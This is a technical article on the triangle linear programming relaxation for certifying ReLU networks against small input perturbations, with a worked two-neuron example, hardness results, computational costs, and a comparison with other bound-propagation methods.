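# The linear programming relaxation for verifying ReLU networks: what it covers and how it compares with semidefinite relaxations

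## Certifying a ReLU network as an optimization problem

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a specified set. Ordinary testing covers only selected inputs, and for image classifiers it is known to miss adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from a correctly classified one but receive a different label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to notice. Attack algorithms can find such inputs, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) points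 out that several defences that had seemed to make networks robust later broke under stronger attacks.

One widely used way to obtain a proof is the linear programming relaxation. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with a few linear inequalities and solves the resulting linear program (LP), which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Efficient LP solvers have existed for decades. Semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxations start from the same optimization problem and take more computation, but they also keep track of products between neurons.

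### The network and the worst-case margin

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a pre-activation a, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and outputs z = max(0, a). The neuron is "on" when a is positive, so that z = a, and "off" when a is negative, so that z = 0. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

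The set of allowed inputs is usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a given image x. This is a box containing every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. Dathathri and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for most of their networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ε = 2/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, 2/255 is two steps on an 8-bit brightness scale.

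Let f_y be the score of the right class and f_i the score of some wrong class. The wrong class's lead at x′ is f_i(x′) − f_y(x′), and the verification problem is to find how large that lead can get:

maximize f_i(x′) − f_y(x′) over all x′ in the ball.

If the maximum is below zero for every wrong class, no allowed change to the image can alter the label. With ten classes, this takes nine maximizations per image. Some papers flip the sign and solve an equivalent minimization. For example, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the right class's lead and checks that the minimum is positive.

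### An example with two neurons

A network small enough to solve by hand shows most of what can go wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

The task is to maximize z1 + z2. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, meaning each may be on or off depending on the input.

Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four cases. The sum z1 + z2 equals 0 when both are off, x1 + x2 when only the first is on, x1 − x2 when only the second is on, and 2·x1 when both are on. None of these expressions exceeds 2 inside the box. The true maximum is 2, because setting x1 = 1 gives z1 = 1 + x2 and z2 = 1 − x2, which add up to 2 for every x2 in the box.

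Now suppose the wrong class's lead is z1 + z2 − 2.5. Its maximum is then −0.5, so the network is robust. The remaining question is whether a given method can prove this without going through all the cases.

### Why the exact answer is hard to get

Checking every case works here because there are only four. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input and the maximization is an LP. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that the reachability problem for a network with no ReLUs also reduces to a linear program. But n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n combinations of states, which is a 91-digit number for 300 neurons.

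An LP solver cannot handle ReLU constraints directly because the set of values they allow is not convex. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The pairs (a, z) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy z = max(0, a), but their midpoint (0, 1) does not.

A cleverer algorithm almost certainly can't avoid the enumeration in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. Their proof had two gaps. It guessed a violating input without bounding how many digits that input might need, and its encoding of true and false as real numbers allowed solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem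 is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. Strictly, the NP-hard task is finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary, coNP-hard task. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this task hard for two-layer, one-output networks over any input region that contains an open set, so the hardness comes from the ReLUs and choosing a simpler region will not remove it.

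*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) includes a remark with a short argument that exact verification is NP-hard. Given any graph, the construction assigns each vertex i an input x_i between 0 and 1. For each edge between i and j, it adds two neurons, ReLU(x_i − x_j) and ReLU(x_j − x_i), whose sum is |x_i − x_j|. The network outputs the total over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, this total is a convex function of each x_i, so moving x_i to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger total, never lowers it. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1, which splits the vertices into two groups, and the output there is the number of edges between the groups. Maximizing this one-hidden-layer network over the box of inputs is thus the same as finding the largest cut of the graph, which is NP-hard.

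Various natural escape routes are closed too:

- Narrow networks do not help. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard for ReLU networks only four neurons wide with a single input in [0, 1].
- Settling for an approximation can fail as well. When the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the changes to all coordinates) measures the perturbation, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of neurons.
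- Nor does the hardness depend on delicately chosen weights, since Soltanalian proved that it survives small random noise on every weight and bias, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms.

These results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues found in practice that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Still, one cannot count on getting an exact answer for a particular large network.

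### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and relaxations

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an input that violates the property. Complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. Salman and colleagues reported that Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, could need several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one input of a 300-neuron network. Current complete tools mostly use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how this recovers completeness when the bounds alone are too loose.

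Incomplete verifiers are sound but not guaranteed to reach an answer. Verification succeeds if the computed bounds are tight enough, and otherwise the outcome is "unknown" (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

Most incomplete verifiers use a convex relaxation. They replace the nonconvex set of allowed neuron values with a larger convex set that contains it, and maximize the wrong class's lead over that set. The larger set still includes the neuron values produced by any allowed input, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the true one. This makes the verifier sound, because a bound below zero means that no allowed input gives the wrong class a lead of zero or more. But the larger set also contains combinations of values that no input produces, and one of these may push the bound above zero when the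 true maximum is below it.

The crudest relaxation of the two-neuron example keeps only the range of each neuron. Since z1 and z2 each lie between 0 and 2, their sum is at most 4. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 while z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same two sums, without the ReLUs, to show that interval arithmetic doubles the true width because it treats dependent quantities as independent. For the robustness question, the interval bound on the wrong class's lead is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Since this is positive, the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the network is robust. The triangle relaxation is tighter and replaces each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities.

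The field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. They also note that soundness is limited in practice because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks run in floating-point arithmetic. Numerical details can therefore determine which side of the boundary a very close case falls on.

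### Squeezing the truth from both sides

It is hard to judge how tight an upper bound is from the bound alone. If it is 1.5, the network may be vulnerable or the relaxation may be loose. An attack provides a lower bound to compare it with.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the ball and computes the gradient of the wrong class's lead with respect to the input. It then takes a small step that should increase the lead, moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. Every point it reaches after this correction is an actual input in the ball, so the largest lead it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. If that lead is above zero, the input is a counterexample, and the network can't be certified on this ball.

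PGD can get stuck. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are on at the starting point (0.5, 0). The gradient points towards larger x1, and the attack soon reaches the true worst case of −0.5. At (−0.5, 0) both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there does not move, and the lead stays at −2.5. Practitioners therefore restart PGD many times. The vision-transformer benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to remove images for which the attack could find adversarial examples. Even if every restart fails, that does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

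The best attack and the interval relaxation together place the example's worst case between −0.5 and 1.5. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, also combines an attack with bounds. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with incomplete bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

Over a whole test set, the same bracket becomes a pair of percentages. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. Accuracy under PGD is the share that stays correctly classified under attack. The network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two, and how far apart they are depends heavily on how the network was trained. Dathathri and colleagues measured both on 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.1:

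| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy with the LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, trained with an LP-based bound | 92.8% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional network, trained only against attacks | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The bracket is under two points wide for the first network. For the second, the LP proved robustness on 2 of 500 images, while the attack failed on more than nine in ten. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the second network is fragile or just hard to verify.

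The second network is verification-agnostic, meaning that its training included no term to make it easier to verify. Training against PGD attacks does not count. Dathathri and colleagues give several reasons to care about such networks. Training for verifiability rules out methods that give good robustness in practice, and production training pipelines are often hard to modify. Sometimes the property being checked also involves a learned network, such as a generative model of lighting changes, and that network is verification-agnostic even if the classifier is not.

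### What "large" has meant

What counts as a large network for verification has changed over time. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before Reluplex could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In 2017, Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, an order-of-magnitude advance.

Three years later, Dathathri and colleagues used the LP as their baseline because it was "a widely used approach for verifying large networks". One of their two convolutional architectures had about 10,000 activations (neuron outputs) and 200,000 parameters, and the other had about 20,000 activations and 2 million parameters. They acknowledged that these were much smaller than modern networks, but said they were ten times larger than any previously feasible for networks not trained to be easy to verify.

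Bound propagation pushes linear bounds through the network layer by layer without calling an LP solver. By November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, had described it as scaling to networks with millions of neurons and had put the practical ceiling for SDP relaxations at about 10 thousand. The limit on bound propagation is now largely GPU memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before any bounds are computed, so they split such layers across two GPUs.

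The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but that figure somewhat overstates what verifiers can handle. Difficulty depends not only on the size of the network but also on how many neurons the allowed inputs can switch on or off. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A one-pixel change leaves far fewer neurons undecided.

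## The triangle relaxation and the linear program built from it

The interval bound of 4 in the two-neuron example does not account for how each neuron's output depends on its input. The triangle relaxation keeps part of this dependence. For each neuron separately, it uses straight lines to bound the output z in terms of the pre-activation a.

### Deriving the three inequalities

A neuron has pre-activation bounds l and u if its pre-activation a lies between them for every allowed input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and the linear equation z = a describes it exactly. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0 is exact. Both kinds of neuron are called stable, and a linear program can include them with no loss.

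An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU over [l, u] is then a bent line, which runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and climbs from there to (u, u). Any convex set that contains this graph must also contain the straight segment from (l, 0) to (u, u). That segment has slope u/(u − l) and equation z = u(a − l)/(u − l). Together with the two pieces of the bent line, it encloses a triangle:

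z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. The triangle contains the graph because every point of the graph satisfies the three inequalities. The first two hold because z = max(0, a). For the third, if a ≤ 0 then z = 0, and the right-hand side is at least zero because a ≥ l. If a > 0 then z = a, and multiplying through by u − l turns the inequality into l(a − u) ≥ 0, which is true because l is negative and a − u is never positive. The corners of the triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph contains these corners and therefore the whole triangle.

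No convex relaxation of a single ReLU neuron can be smaller than the triangle, even if it uses curved constraints. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded activation function, the best convex relaxation is the region between the greatest convex function below the activation and the smallest concave function above it. For the ReLU, the lower function is the ReLU itself and the upper one is the straight segment along the top of the triangle.

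The looseness of the relaxation depends on l and u. The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). This height is 1 for bounds of −2 and 2, but less than 0.1 for bounds of −0.1 and 2, because the neuron is on for nearly all of that interval and is therefore almost linear.

### Where the triangle came from

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these inequalities as part of a complete verifier called Planet, so many papers call them the Planet relaxation. Planet searched through combinations of on and off states with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments that meet a set of logical conditions. Before each new guess, Planet used an LP solver to check whether the states already fixed were possible under the relaxation. If they were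 not, it could discard every combination that included them.

The inequalities also helped other solvers. On 500 problems from a small vehicle-collision network, Ehlers found that the commercial optimizer Gurobi and the logic solver Yices were too slow to be practical without them. With the inequalities added, Gurobi was a little faster than Planet in most cases.

Ehlers gave similar inequalities for max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, and called them the tightest possible linear constraints. The triangle is optimal for the ReLU, but Salman and colleagues point out that Ehlers's inequalities are not optimal for max pooling. For inputs a1 and a2 between 0 and 1, his upper inequality on the output z is z ≤ a1 + a2, which allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1 and the true output is 1.

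### The same triangle from a mixed-integer program

There is another route to the triangle. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values, and it can represent a ReLU exactly. The standard encoding, which *DCEmbed* (2026) writes out in full, adds a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

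With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a forces z = a. With δ = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, which forces z = 0. Only unstable neurons need a δ.

The whole-number requirement is what makes the problem hard. Suppose δ may instead take any value from 0 to 1. A pair (a, z) is then allowed if some δ in that range satisfies both upper inequalities. The inequality z ≤ uδ requires δ ≥ z/u. The other one rearranges to δ ≤ (a − l − z)/(−l). A suitable δ can exist only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one:

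z/u ≤ (a − l − z)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by −lu, which is positive, gives −lz ≤ u(a − l − z). Collecting the z terms gives z(u − l) ≤ u(a − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle. For every point of the triangle, some δ between 0 and 1 also satisfies the constraints, so the two relaxations allow exactly the same pairs (a, z). *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) states the same replacement for a whole network. The replacement works there because each δ appears only in its own neuron's constraints, so the δs can be eliminated one by one.

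A mixed-integer solver usually starts by dropping the whole-number requirement and solving the resulting LP. With this encoding of a ReLU network, its first bound is therefore the same as the triangle LP's, unless the solver makes its own improvements.

### The full linear program

Let z(0) be the network's input, and let a(k) and z(k) be the vectors of pre-activations and outputs in hidden layer k, for k = 1 to K. Layer k has weight matrix W(k) and constant vector b(k). The wrong class's lead is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, c·z(K) + c0, where c is the wrong class's output weights minus the right class's and c0 is the same difference between their constants. The triangle LP maximizes this lead subject to the following constraints:

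- Each input coordinate stays within ε of its value in the original image.
- a(k) = W(k)z(k−1) + b(k) for every hidden layer.
- z = a for every neuron with l ≥ 0, and z = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0.
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

Like any convex relaxation, this LP gives an upper bound on the true maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also writes the problem as a maximization, and notes that the numbers of variables and constraints grow only linearly with the number of neurons.

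For a network with d inputs and n hidden neurons, s of them unstable, the LP has d + 2n variables and 2d + 2n + 2s constraints: 2d for the input box, n for the pre-activations, n − s for the stable neurons and 3s for the triangles. One of the networks that Salman and colleagues tested on MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if all 200 neurons were unstable, the LP would have 1,184 variables and 2,368 constraints.

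These counts understate the data, because each pre-activation equation contains a whole row of weights. In the same network, the two hidden layers' equations contain 88,400 weights. Still, a single LP of this kind is a moderate problem, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call it relatively easy to solve in practice.

### Solving the two-neuron example

In the running example, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. The upper edges of the two triangles are therefore:

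z1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, z2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2.

Adding them cancels x2 and leaves z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, the LP's maximum is at most 3. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = z2 = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and reaches 3, so the LP's maximum is exactly 3, halfway between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4.

The LP gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the wrong class's lead, z1 + z2 − 2.5. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1.5 but still positive, so the answer remains "unknown". If the constant were −3.2 instead, the LP would prove robustness but the interval bound would not.

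The gap comes from treating the neurons separately. At x = (1, 0), both pre-activations and both real outputs equal 1, but each neuron's triangle allows an output of 1.5. For the first neuron, the (pre-activation, output) point (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two real points on its graph, (2, 2) with weight 3/4 and (−2, 0) with weight 1/4, which come from the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second neuron reaches 1.5 by the same kind of average, but its points come from the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

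So each neuron gets its own worst case, even though both share the same two inputs. No single mixture of inputs could produce both averages, because z1 + z2 is at most 2 at every real input, so its average is too. Salman and colleagues stress that the triangle is "optimal" only as a convex relaxation of a single nonlinear constraint. Combining the best relaxation of each neuron does not give the best relaxation of the network.

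### Computing the bounds layer by layer

Constructing the LP's triangles requires l and u for every hidden neuron. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic easily computes these bounds exactly, because each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently. It finds the maximum by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes its term larger.

Interval arithmetic can continue into deeper layers by using each layer's output ranges as the next layer's input ranges. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives the formulas. Linear programs are tighter because they can take into account some of the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic ignores. The procedure runs from the input towards the output:

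1. Compute exact bounds for the first hidden layer, and write an equation for each stable neuron and a triangle for each unstable one.
2. For each neuron in the second layer, solve two LPs over the constraints written so far. One maximizes the neuron's pre-activation to get u, and the other minimizes it to get l.
3. Use these bounds to write the second layer's equations and triangles, then do the same for the third layer, and so on.
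4. Once every hidden layer has its constraints, maximize the lead of each wrong class.

Researchers in mathematical optimization call this optimization-based bound tightening. Replacing the LPs in step 2 with mixed-integer programs would give exact bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) rejects that option because solving them soon takes more time than the tighter bounds save later.

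Loose bounds on one layer loosen the bounds computed for the next, because widening [l, u] enlarges the feasible set. The ReLU's graph over [l, u] is part of its graph over any wider interval, so the triangle for [l, u] lies inside the triangle for the wider interval. Salman and colleagues warn that this loosening can be a serious problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the running example has a third neuron in a second layer:

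z3 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 2.5).

Its pre-activation a3 never rises above −0.5, so the neuron is always off. But suppose its bounds come from interval arithmetic or from the triangle LP, and a final LP then maximizes z3:

| Source of the bounds on a3 | l | u | Largest z3 in the final LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Triangle LPs | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact calculation | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

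The final LP limits a3 to at most 0.5 in the first two rows. But in the first row, the neuron's upper edge is z3 ≤ 1.5(a3 + 2.5)/4, so z3 can still reach 1.125 when a3 = 0.5. If the wrong class's lead were z3 − 1, the triangle LPs would bound it by −0.5 and verify the network, while interval bounds followed by an exactly solved LP would give a bound of 0.125 and fail to verify it.

Ehlers's original procedure, Planet, searched for a violating input, so it also added the conditions for a violation to the bounding LPs. The bounds l and u then had to hold only for inputs that might violate the property, which could narrow the interval between them. Planet repeated the whole pass until the total change in the bounds fell below 1.0, with a cap on the number of updates for very large networks.

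### Three versions of the method

The phrase "the LP bound" can refer to calculations that need very different amounts of computation. Salman and colleagues compare three of them. The one that needs the least computation relies on duality. Every maximization LP has a companion minimization problem, called its dual, and any feasible choice of the dual's variables gives a valid upper bound on the LP's value. The best choice gives that value exactly. Salman and colleagues use a greedy method, published by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in 2018, that sets these variables by a fixed rule in one backward pass through the network. This gives a valid bound without an LP solver.

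| Version | Pre-activation bounds | Final bound | LPs per image, with n hidden neurons and ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | Greedy | Greedy | 0 |
| LP-LAST | Greedy | Exact LP | 9 |
| LP-ALL | Exact LPs | Exact LP | About 2n + 9 |

Each version is at least as tight as the one above it. LP-LAST uses the same triangles as LP-GREEDY but finds the true optimum over them, and LP-ALL also makes the triangles smaller. A result reported for "the LP" therefore depends on where the pre-activation bounds came from, because a final LP solved exactly with loose bounds can give a value well above that of LP-ALL. In the table for the third neuron, the final LP with loose bounds gives 1.125, while LP-ALL gives 0.5.

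The greedy version is a form of bound propagation, a family of methods that includes many of the fastest verifiers. In the running example it would give the same bound as the LP, since adding the two upper edges already gives 3.

### What LP-ALL costs

LP-LAST needs nine LPs per image, whatever the size of the network. With LP-ALL, larger networks require more LPs, and each LP is also larger. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) puts the number of LPs at twice the number of neurons and says that the computation scales badly for deep and large networks.

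For an example network of 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues count roughly 10,000 LPs per image, or 100,000 for ten images. At about 10 seconds per LP, these would take a million seconds, or around 11 days. The estimate is low because they count one LP per neuron, and computing both l and u takes two. Even at this rate, verifying all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 30 years on one machine.

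The LPs within a layer are independent, so they can be solved in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. For their experiments, Salman and colleagues ran around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, which took more than 22 CPU-years. With so many short jobs, even small scheduling delays would have added up to a large overhead.

Their timings could be improved. They used ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they found for the task, and their code did not exploit stable neurons. They suggest that not exploiting stable neurons may explain why their LPs took longer on robustly trained networks than on ordinary ones, the reverse of what happens with mixed-integer solvers. But even with much faster solves, the total time would still be long. *DCEmbed* limits each bound-tightening solve to 0.1 seconds and still reports that preprocessing time can be substantial. Under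 that limit, a network with 10,000 neurons could take up to 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, per image.

General LP solvers are also poorly suited to the hardware that neural networks run on. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, and interior-point methods solve a large system of linear equations at every step. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that precise solvers rely on sparse linear algebra (calculations on matrices that are mostly zeros), which GPUs do not easily speed up. Bound propagation mostly needs matrix products, which GPUs compute efficiently.

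This was still a practical obstacle in November 2026. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes linear programming as "CPU-centric" and says its own exact LP step has no GPU support. But the method beat state-of-the-art GPU branch and bound on some of the hardest problems in its tests, which involved safety properties of physical control systems. A slow exact step can be worthwhile if it leaves far fewer cases to check.

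### First-order solvers on GPUs

First-order methods may remove part of this obstacle. The leading one for LPs is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which improves solutions to the LP and its dual together. *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) explains that each step needs only two sparse matrix-vector multiplications and some simple vector arithmetic, which suit a GPU. But PDHG converges slowly, so users usually stop it at a much less accurate solution than simplex or interior-point methods would give.

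Solving the LP inexactly can make verification unsound. A feasible but suboptimal solution has a value below the LP's maximum, and that value may also be below the network's true worst case. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid upper bound, because its value is never below the LP's maximum. Salman and colleagues note that a dual method can therefore stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

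*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) applies PDHG to bound tightening. The LPs that bound different variables share the same constraints and differ only in their objectives. The solver can therefore stack their current solutions as the columns of one matrix and update them all with a single matrix product. On a scheduling test problem, multiplying 512 columns took no longer than multiplying 32.

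To keep the bounds safe, they require the dual solution to satisfy its constraints to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. They then loosen each computed bound by a margin based on the solver's tolerance and replace the old bound only if the new one improves it by more than 10⁻⁴.

On a set of neural network verification problems, Blin and colleagues' solver on one GPU was 25.7 times faster on average than Gurobi's simplex method solving the LPs one at a time. They interpret this as matching about 26 CPU cores under ideal parallel conditions. That is a useful gain, but Salman and colleagues had 1,000 nodes. Blin and colleagues compute bounds on all the variables over one fixed set of constraints, while LP-ALL could batch only the LPs within a layer, because later triangles depend on earlier results. If the same speed-up applied to the 11-day example, ten images would take about 11 hours.

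## The argument that this linear program covers other relaxations

Dathathri and colleagues chose the triangle LP as their baseline partly because it was widely used and partly because Salman and colleagues had shown it "to encompass other relaxations". They list six methods: Wong and Kolter's dual method, a second dual method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, Fast-Lin, CROWN, and two methods based on interval bounds. If the claim holds, a verifier that gives tighter bounds than the LP also gives tighter bounds than all six.

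Other researchers rely on the same result. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) cites it for the statement that several fast verifiers are special cases of CROWN or different views of it. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues read it as a limit on every fast propagation-based verifier of the time. In August 2026, *(DNN)²* still cited it as the reason scalable LP-type methods can fail to prove true properties.

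### The argument by premises

The argument of Salman and colleagues rests on four premises:

1. Each covered method relaxes every neuron separately. Given bounds l and u, it replaces z = max(0, a) with a lower limit and an upper limit on z. Both limits depend only on a and hold for every a between l and u. The lower limit is convex and the upper one concave, so the region between them is convex. The equations that link one layer to the next stay exact.
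2. The triangle lies inside every such region, because it is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over [l, u].
3. A narrower interval gives a triangle that lies inside the wider interval's triangle.
4. The maximum of a function over a set is never larger than its maximum over a bigger set that contains it.

The second premise is enough to compare two methods that use the same bounds l and u. But methods usually compute their own bounds, so the comparison has to be made layer by layer.

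Let M be any covered method. In the first hidden layer, LP-ALL's intervals are exact, so M's intervals contain them. Suppose that M's intervals contain LP-ALL's in every layer up to layer k. For each neuron in those layers, LP-ALL's triangle lies inside the triangle for M's interval, and that triangle lies inside M's region. M therefore allows every combination of neuron values that LP-ALL allows.

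A pre-activation in layer k + 1 is a linear function of the outputs of layer k. LP-ALL computes its exact maximum over the smaller set, while M's upper bound is at least the maximum over the larger set. M's u is therefore no lower than LP-ALL's, and for the same reason M's l is no higher. The containment carries over to layer k + 1, and by induction to every hidden layer. The wrong class's lead is also a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, so LP-ALL's bound on it is at least as tight as M's.

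The induction holds even if M solves its own relaxation poorly, since that only loosens M's bound. It also holds for a verifier that runs several of these methods and keeps the tightest bound for each neuron, because none of those bounds can be tighter than LP-ALL's.

Salman and colleagues' framework covers any convex set of inputs and many activation functions besides the ReLU, and they say it extends to convolutional layers and skip connections. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation in the framework is a linear program.

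### What the first premise gives up

The bounds l and u limit each pre-activation separately, so together they define a box. The pre-activations that can occur usually fill only part of it. In the two-neuron example, a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2. As x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], the pair (a1, a2) fills a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around this diamond has twice its area and includes (2, 2), which no input produces.

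The LP still partly accounts for the diamond, because it keeps the equations for a1 and a2, which make (2, 2) infeasible. But the triangles are built to hold over the whole box, so they are looser than the diamond alone would require. Salman and colleagues list this as one of three sources of looseness, along with the loss that builds up as bounds pass from layer to layer and the loss at each unstable ReLU.

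Chiu and colleagues use "geometric loss" to mean the loss from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler one. For example, the box around a Euclidean ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does, or 10 times as far in 100 dimensions. Their "functional loss" is the loss from using worse linear bounds than the simpler set would allow.

### How each method loosens the triangle

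Most fast verifiers keep the triangle's upper edge but replace its two lower inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, with a single line. With exactly one line above and one below, a verifier can eliminate the neurons by substitution and needs no LP solver. These verifiers differ in which lower line they use.

**Interval bounds** keep only the constraint 0 ≤ z ≤ u for an unstable neuron, so the region is a rectangle.

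**Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify** use a lower line parallel to the upper edge:

u·a/(u − l) ≤ z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The region is a parallelogram, and it allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. When a lies between −2 and 2, z can fall to −1 at a = −2. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin and also proved the hardness of approximation. Salman and colleagues note that the three methods give numerically identical bounds, although their developers started from different ideas.

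**CROWN and DeepPoly** choose the lower line separately for each neuron, using z ≥ 0 or z ≥ a, whichever leaves the smaller region. The region between the lower line and the upper edge has area u(u − l)/2 with z ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with z ≥ a, so the slope is 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise. The two methods give the same bounds.

The area of each region measures how loose the relaxation is. The triangle has area −lu/2 and the parallelogram has twice that. The CROWN region is never larger than the parallelogram, and their areas are equal when u = −l. For bounds of −2 and 2, the areas are 2 for the triangle, 4 for both the parallelogram and the CROWN region, and 8 for the rectangle.

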